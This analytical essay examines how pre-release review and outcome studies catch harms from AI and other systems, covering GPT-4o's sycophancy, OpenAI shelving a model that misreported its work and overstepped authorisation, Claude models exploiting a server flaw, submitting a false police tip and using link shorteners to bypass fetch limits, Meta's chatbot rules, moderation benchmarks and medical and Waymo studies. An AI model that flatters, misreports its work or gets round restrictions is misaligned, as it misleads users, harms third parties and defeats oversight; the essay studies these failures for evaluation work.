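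On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and completed the rollout the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes the review of the update in unusual detail.

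The fault probably came from training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write the kind of response that its reward signals score highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

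OpenAI's review of a new version included these checks:

- Offline tests used fixed sets of questions to measure mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results for this update generally looked good.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and also covered questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI had tests for deception and made-up facts too, but it used them mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch.
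- In spot checks, which the staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers spent time talking to the new version. Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could see how they reacted to it. They seemed to like it.

OpenAI's release process for the GPT-4o update had no test that tracked sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk in the model for a while and had research projects on related problems. OpenAI reserves red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, so the update may not have had any.

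The company released the new version because its metrics were good, even though testers were uneasy about it. Staff watched how people used it for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

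The case supports the use of expert judgment, because the spot checks were the only part of the review that gave any warning. But the warning was vague, since nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. How seriously OpenAI should have taken it also depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they had said the same about four of the last five updates, their unease would have meant little. OpenAI's account doesn't include this rate, but the company could probably calculate it from its own records.

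Sign-off worked poorly in this case. The testers had reported their doubts, and the people who approved the release knew about them. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call". Better testing might have made the warning more specific, but that would not have helped if the approvers had still given more weight to the user trial.

The user trial tested outcomes, but it failed because it measured the wrong ones. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the model. A flattering model can do well on all of these. Training had also rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up, so the trial was partly checking whether the training had worked. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Staff could have tested for the harm itself by reading a random sample of replies and counting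 those that praised a bad idea, or by asking users a week later whether they regretted following the model's advice.

Ordinary use exposed the fault within about three days because the fault was common and easy to see in a single reply. A rare or slow harm would have taken much longer to surface. The gradual rollout also protected few people, because OpenAI completed it before the two days of monitoring began. OpenAI does not estimate how many users the update harmed.

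OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a new version before launch. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model that its own researchers had doubts about. GPT-6.1 Astra was due to launch in October. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes two respects in which it was worse than its predecessor:

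- It was more deceptive. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done.
- It went beyond what users had authorised. It would press on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

The second problem may be a side effect of the model's main strength. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A more persistent agent will finish more tasks, but it is also more likely to look for ways around restrictions.

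Here the review worked at every step. Researchers found and reported the faults, and OpenAI stopped the release. In one respect, the decision was easier than the one about GPT-4o. The model had also done badly on formal alignment tests, so nobody had to rely on a feeling that something was wrong.

OpenAI may also have learned from the earlier case. In April 2025 it used its deception tests mainly to track progress. In September 2026 it gave deception as one of two reasons for shelving a model. That is what we would expect if the company had kept its promise, but much else had changed by then. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment thresholds, so a model with the same faults might have passed a few months earlier. Beaumont reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models again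 the week before the announcement, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites. OpenAI also had a political reason to look careful, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

It is less clear who decided to shelve the model. Jain explained the decision publicly, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out who decides about dangerous capabilities, but a model that misreports its own work is a different kind of problem.

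Outside experts welcomed the decision but could not judge the evidence for it. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from several of them the next day. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation, and wanted a way to determine how companies make such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. OpenAI's public statements about the model included neither test scores nor a pass mark, which would at least have shown whether it failed narrowly or badly.

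Use confirmed the fault in GPT-4o, but customers never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can check the decision to shelve it in the same way. More openness would only partly solve this problem. Astra may have behaved worse in tests than it would have in real work, in which case the decision was a false alarm. OpenAI could reduce the doubt by running its deployment simulation on Astra and publishing how often it misbehaved compared with its predecessor. Even if the decision was a false alarm, it probably did much less harm than releasing an agent that misleads people about what it has done in their accounts.

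### Claude on real websites

Some faults affect real systems while the developer is still testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described four kinds of action that Claude models had taken on real systems. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

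The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out. One of the pages was about an unsolved murder, and the model sent in a tip that it had invented, from someone who claimed to have seen a person matching the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates:

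| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |

The police system flagged the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it. Either the spam filter or luck prevented the harm. Anthropic's own checks came more than two months too late, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

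Like a checklist with a missing item, the instructions for this test told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A person would probably have seen that a murder tip line was the wrong place for a practice exercise. Anthropic had released the model, Haiku 4.5, in October 2025, so it had passed its release review months before it sent the tip.

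Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts of what its models had done, starting in July 2026. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the company looked first for serious security incidents and only later for milder misbehaviour. This order makes sense, but it partly explains why evidence of the false tip went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for ten weeks.

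Anthropic's first search for serious incidents missed one. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The company that built the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records to share with METR, and those records revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Outside scrutiny helped here because preparing for it led staff to find the gap themselves.

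Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious.

The new search found all four known incidents, which served as an informal test, much like planted faults. This is encouraging, but the true sensitivity could still be as low as about 40%, and the search's designers already knew what these incidents looked like. The first scan had found three of the four and missed the other because it did not cover the right records, so a better detector would not have helped.

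Anthropic has since changed how it runs its tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for models trying to escape their test environment or unexpectedly getting onto the internet. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, the company also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring was reliable. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic, the new tools blocked every case in the October report. A harder test would use cases the tools' designers had never seen and measure how much legitimate work the tools blocked.

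Testing without internet access prevents the harm but is less like real use. Customers will let Claude browse, so a model tested only offline could reach them with the same habits. Anthropic will need a safe way to observe its models on realistic websites, such as copies that can receive a form without passing it on.

Rijo notes that the October report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs in which Claude misbehaved. Three bad actions in a thousand runs would be a serious problem with the model, while with three in a hundred million, the main problem would be finding them. The review was also unfinished, so the four categories may be incomplete.

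### When reviewers approve the harm

Reviewers can also approve a harmful behaviour that they clearly see. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed it was genuine. The company removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and said they had been a mistake and contradicted its policies.

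More testing of the chatbots would not have helped, because a tester who got a flirtatious reply to a child would have checked the rules and marked it as acceptable. An automated grader using the same rules would have done the same, and a forecast based on its grades could have been perfectly accurate even though none of these replies counted as faults. Adding signers did not help either, perhaps because they were all approving one long document and each department assumed that another had read the difficult parts closely.

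Even if the approval was an oversight, as Meta's explanation implies, sign-off still failed, because several departments approved text that the company could not defend when a reporter asked about it. The report is good evidence of what the rules allowed, but the rules alone do not show how many children had such conversations.

One remedy is to have people who did not write the standard, including some from outside the company, review it before anyone tests a model against it. They could start with the examples of acceptable answers, which are much easier to judge than general principles. For example, most people would accept a rule that chatbots should be "engaging" but object to a sample reply that flirts with a child.

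### Public failures and automated safeguards

Single cases do not show which failures are typical. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents with chatbots and similar systems and kept the 68 for which it could document the conversation. More than a third of these involved false or invented information. It attributed 76% of the 68 incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse by users and 9% to technical faults. In 69% of cases the failure led to no change in the system, and in 12% the company shut the system down.

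They also wrote a corrected version of each conversation, which gave them 68 bad conversations and 68 good ones. They ran all of these through ten moderation systems, programs that are supposed to flag harmful text, and through three general-purpose language models that had instructions to look for the same kinds of harm. The results for some of them were:

| System | Failures caught, of 68 | Good conversations flagged, of 68 |
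|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| LangchainEval | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The false alarm rates here differ from the published ones because they are the share of good conversations that were flagged, while the paper's "false positive rate" is the share of flags that were wrong. LLM Guard wrongly flagged 35 conversations, which is 40% of its 87 flags but 51% of the good conversations.

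Many of the moderation systems understandably did badly, because most judge one message at a time or handle longer conversations poorly, and a program without a source of facts cannot detect that a confident answer is false. The general-purpose models did much better, but they had help from instructions that listed ten categories of harm the researchers had drawn up from these same incidents. Some of the incidents were also famous enough that they may have been in the models' training data.

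The comparison also favoured some of the simpler systems. For those that could not process a whole conversation, Le Jeune and colleagues counted a failure as caught if the system flagged either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, but in the corrected conversations they checked only the replies. A filter that flagged an offensive question but not the answer would therefore be credited with catching the failure, without being marked down for a false alarm in the corrected conversation.

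The collection could also be biased in the opposite direction, making filters look worse than they are. If some of these chatbots already had filters when they failed, then for those chatbots it contains only the failures that got past the filters. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating such a small set as a quantitative benchmark and acknowledge that it leaves out incidents companies kept private.

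This experiment does not measure expert review. The filters only had to recognise a bad conversation they were given, whereas a reviewer before release has to think of the situation and make the model fail. GPT-4o's 90% therefore does not predict what a red team using GPT-4o would find. The collection also provides little evidence about faults like the one in the April 2025 update, because none of its ten categories is about excessive agreement, and a single flattering reply may look harmless. A direct test would give reviewers the pre-release versions of the original chatbots and count how many of the 68 failures the reviewers could provoke. Some of those chatbots no longer exist, but developers could run this test on newer ones if they kept a copy of each version they released.

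### Why the cases do not give a rate

The cases failed, or succeeded, at different points:

| Case | Found in time? | Reported to those in charge? | Acted on? | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Partly, as a feeling that something was off | Yes | No, OpenAI released it | Two days of use by the public |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes, OpenAI shelved it | Internal tests |
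| Claude's false police tip | No | Only after 72 days | Afterwards, by cutting internet access | A review of old transcripts |
| Claude's January break-in | No | Only after about seven months | Afterwards, by a much wider search | Gathering records for METR |
| Meta's chatbot rules | The rules stated the behaviour openly | Yes, to several departments | No, they approved it | A reporter's questions |

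These five cases were chosen because they are well documented and different from one another, so the one success among them can't be used to estimate the sensitivity of review. Misses are also more likely than successes to appear in public records. Adding three more shelved models to the table would raise the apparent success rate from 20% to 50% without any change in how well companies review their systems.

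The rows also count different things. One is a whole release, another is a single form on a website, and another is a passage in a rulebook that may have affected many conversations. GPT-6.1 Astra counts as a success only if its faults would have mattered in use. Most of the details come from the companies, which decided how much to disclose. OpenAI also wrote its account of GPT-4o after it knew the outcome.

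## Outcome studies of rare and slow harms

A single case can show that a fault got past reviewers. To calculate a rate of harm, researchers have to count everyone who used the system and everyone who was harmed. They must also estimate how many of the people harmed would have suffered the same harm without the system, which is often harder.

### What each design needs

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to use the system or go without it, follow both groups, and compare an outcome they chose beforehand. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the system is the likely cause of any difference too large to be luck.

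A staged release can work like a trial if the developer picks the first users at random and compares them with those still waiting for access.

In a cohort study, people choose how much to use the system, and researchers track what happens to them. Such a study can cover many people over many years, but heavy users may have differed from light users from the start.

Continuous monitoring collects logs, complaints or measurements for as long as the system runs. It covers more of the system's use than other methods do, but it usually has no comparison group.

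| Design | People | Time | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Hundreds for a common harm, tens of thousands or more for a rare one | At least as long as the harm takes to appear | A main result chosen in advance, measured the same way in both groups |
| Staged release | Enough in the first stage to show the harm | Each stage has to outlast the delay | Something the developer can check before the next stage |
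| Cohort study | Often many thousands, with different amounts of use | Years, unless records already exist | A result in the records, plus facts about the people for adjustment |
| Continuous monitoring | Ideally every user | The life of the system | An event that leaves a trace somebody will look at |

If a harm already affects a share p of people, showing that a system has doubled that share takes far more users than the 3/p needed to see a single case. For an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the usual formula gives about 23.5/p people in each group. That is 23,500 per group if the harm normally affects 1 person in 1,000, and 2.35 million if it affects 1 in 100,000. Loneliness and missed cancers both occur without AI, so studies of them need the larger sample.

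### Four weeks with a chatbot

The best-known trial of emotional dependence on a chatbot came from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen), which made nine groups of about 109 people.

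After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice reported slightly less emotional dependence than those who used text. The regression coefficients were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people.

This second finding is weaker evidence about cause because participants chose how long to talk, and growing dependence might have led them to use the chatbot more. When the researchers adjusted for time, they also lost some of the protection of random assignment in comparing the voices with text. Participants averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral one and 4.35 with text. If a voice makes people more dependent partly by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes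 that part of its effect.

The study had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the drop. According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers first measured dependence at the end of week one, so they would have missed any change during that week.

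The trial was also too small and too short to provide much evidence about severe cases. If 1 user in 1,000 became seriously dependent within a month, we would expect about one case among the 981 participants. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

A reviewer could have foreseen the general danger and known to measure dependence, because researchers had already described harmful dependence on Replika, a companion chatbot. But the reviewer might well have expected the engaging voice to cause the most dependence, and the trial found the opposite at typical levels of use. The developer could therefore have restricted the wrong version.

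Short daily sessions also leave out a problem that OpenAI described in August 2025. In *Helping people when they need it most*, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that violated its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

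A reviewer who foresaw that the safeguards might weaken over a long conversation could have tested this quickly, because a program can play the user and send hundreds of messages in a day. The test would show whether the safeguards weaken, but not how many people are harmed as a result.

### Endoscopists after a period of using AI

Some slow harms appear only when the AI is off. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors who get used to this help may become worse at finding adenomas without it.

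Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

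A later Norwegian trial did not find such a fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
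| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Detection without AI, after using it | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| Odds ratio (plausible range) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |

A heavier workload is a plausible rival explanation for the fall in the Polish study, as Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon.

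In the Polish study, doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. This also suggests that something about the later period, such as the patients or the pace of work, may have lowered detection with and without AI. But relying on the software could make doctors less attentive even while they are using it, so this does not rule out a loss of skill.

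The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so improvement through practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, whose skills should have been more stable, detection fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The studies suggest that a loss of skill as large as the Polish figure is unlikely to be universal, but a smaller one remains possible.

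Reviewers foresaw this harm in 2019, when the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of it, two years before the Polish centres introduced the software. But nobody could tell from the warning whether doctors would lose skill, or how much. Testing the software's accuracy would not have helped, because the possible harm is in how doctors perform without the software.

Budzyń and colleagues point out that if the loss of skill is real, trials that compare colonoscopies with and without AI may exaggerate the software's benefit, because doctors may already be doing worse than usual on the days without AI.

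### Cancers that appear after a clear scan

Outcomes in breast screening can take a long time to count, even when researchers know exactly what to look for. A new screening method may find more cancers without helping patients much, because some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next screening. These cancers are typically more aggressive.

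In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, in MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Half had ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. For the other half, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them.

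| | With AI support | Ordinary screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first women joined in April 2021. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, all participants had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025, and the final results came out the next month, nearly five years after enrolment began.

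MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the ordinary rate, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. AI support passed because the top of that range is below 1.20. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that chance could explain, though the university presents the result as fewer missed cancers.

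The published sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may still save lives later, or some may never have harmed anyone. Telling which would take longer follow-up, ideally with a count of deaths.

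A reviewer could have correctly guessed this result from earlier reports of the trial, which showed that AI support found 29% more cancers. But the follow-up was needed to rule out the possibility that radiologists with AI were finding harmless cancers and missing dangerous ones. Many Swedish regions had already started to introduce the method when the final results appeared.

### Waymo and the school buses

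Studying rare harms requires a very large amount of use, which a fleet of self-driving cars provides. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025. American traffic laws require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, but some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too soon.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated August 20. The cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move.

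| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new software widely |
| September 22 | Waymo's monitoring records the first case it knows of, and a Waymo car passes a stopped bus in Atlanta |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs a fix in stages |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

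Waymo's own monitoring found cases of its vehicles driving around stopped school buses, and its engineers noticed in October that these were becoming more frequent. NHTSA acted on a news report about the Atlanta incident. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it reasoned that other cases had probably already occurred, given how many miles Waymo's vehicles had driven.

Cameras on the school buses provided the most useful independent count of violations. The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin school district to review its own footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. By November 24, the district had documented 19 violations. That day, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on one eight days later. It knew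 of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

A reviewer could have foreseen the danger, since the law describes the situation precisely. The known violations occurred very roughly once per million miles, so ordinary test driving would have found the fault slowly. A few hundred simulated encounters with stopped school buses might have exposed it much sooner, but the company would have had to repeat them after every update, including updates to parts of the software that seem unrelated to buses.

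The fix did not end the violations. Waymo believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). The Austin district reported five violations after a November 5 letter from Waymo reassuring it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those cars may not have had the fix yet. But more violations followed the recall, and the district's count had reached 23 by late January, as Education Week (2026) reported.

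One later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12. The car's system prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, a failure that a review of the software alone would have missed.

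In November 2026, NHTSA opened its query because most of the violations it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so most violations could have come afterwards even if the weekly rate fell. For example, 20 violations in the nine weeks before the fix and 25 in the 45 weeks after it would be a 75% fall in the weekly rate. NHTSA has not published the total, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query is still open, so it is too early to say how well the fix worked.

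### Safety problems after drug approval

Drugs have a longer track record than any AI system. Companies usually have to test a new drug in clinical trials before approval, so its review includes far more outcome data than the review of a typical AI release, but many problems still appear only after approval.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. It counted 123 safety events: 61 new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label), 59 safety communications from the regulator, and three withdrawals for safety reasons. Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one event.

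The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, and for a quarter of the affected drugs it took more than six years. Part of the delay comes from the size and length of the trials. Most of the main trials behind drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, so they can easily miss a side effect that is rare or takes a year to develop.

These events do not mean that reviewers were wrong to approve a third of the drugs. Doctors can often manage a risk once they know about it, and regulators withdrew only three of the products. Like the count of device recalls, this count omits problems that nobody noticed.

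AI developers would struggle to match even this record. Many replace their models within months, so a problem that took four years to surface would appear long after the model was retired. Investigators would have to work out which of several models had caused it, and users may have switched between them without noticing.

### The case against relying on outcomes

An outcome study can detect a harm only after some people have suffered it. In the earlier calculation, a trial large enough to detect a doubling of some harm would produce about 24 extra cases among the people using the system. This number stays the same however rare the harm is, because a rarer harm requires a proportionally larger trial. Twenty-four extra cases might be acceptable if the harm is feeling lonelier, but not if it is death. Researchers can reduce the number of people harmed by checking results partway through and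 stopping early, though early results are more likely to be misleading.

The Polish study shows how hard it is to interpret weak signals. A six-point fall in detection would matter to patients, but even after adjusting for age and sex, the researchers could not separate the effect of AI from that of a busier clinic. Monitoring has the same problem when the harm is common for other reasons. If a million people use a chatbot, some will become depressed that year for reasons unrelated to it.

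A study may also measure the wrong outcome, as OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update did by measuring approval rather than harm. A chatbot developer can read conversations, but it usually cannot see whether a user has stopped meeting friends. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, argues that standard AI tests mostly judge immediate outputs and miss longer-term effects, such as changes in people's behaviour. It proposes using red teaming to find failures and field testing to learn how often they occur in regular use, but it does not show how well such studies would work.

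The objection is strongest when the harm is irreversible. If a model helped someone cause an epidemic, withdrawing the model would not stop the epidemic, and a developer that had published the model's weights could not withdraw it at all. For such harms, a developer can monitor precursors, lesser events that usually come before the harm. Illegal passes of school buses are precursors of a child's death, and because they are much more common, Waymo and the school districts could count them before anyone was hurt. This works only if the precursor is known and there is time to react to it.

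Waiting for outcomes before release can also do harm if the system turns out to be good. In MASAI, ordinary screening found 76 fewer cancers than screening with AI support. Some of the women whose cancers ordinary screening missed might have benefited from earlier treatment.

### Choosing a method by frequency, delay and severity

| Harm | Example | Main method | What reviewers can add |
|---|---|---|---|
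| Common, quick and reversible | A chatbot flatters its users | Staged release with a measure of the harm itself | Tests for known versions of the fault |
| Common and slow | Users become dependent, or doctors lose skill | Randomised trial with long follow-up, or a cohort study if a trial is impractical | A prediction of what to measure and for how long |
| Rare, quick and visible | A car passes a stopped school bus | Continuous monitoring, with records from outside the company | Repeated tests of the dangerous situation |
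| Rare and slow | A serious side effect appears after years | Large cohort study linked to health or other independent records | A plausible mechanism that tells researchers where to look |
| Catastrophic or irreversible | A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Review before release, with limits on access | Most of the protection, supported by monitoring of precursors |

Developers should usually consider how severe a harm is before how common or quick it is. A common, quick harm would be easy to measure in a staged release, but if it could kill people, the developer should look for it in simulations or under close supervision before letting anyone use the system freely.

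Frequency is harder to judge in advance because it depends on the unit of measurement. The school bus fault was rare per mile but may have been fairly common per encounter with a stopped bus.

A study of slow change needs a baseline from before the system is in use. The Polish researchers could look for a loss of skill only because the centres had records of how well their doctors performed without AI. A hospital that expects such a loss should measure detection before it switches the software on, and then continue to run some sessions without it.
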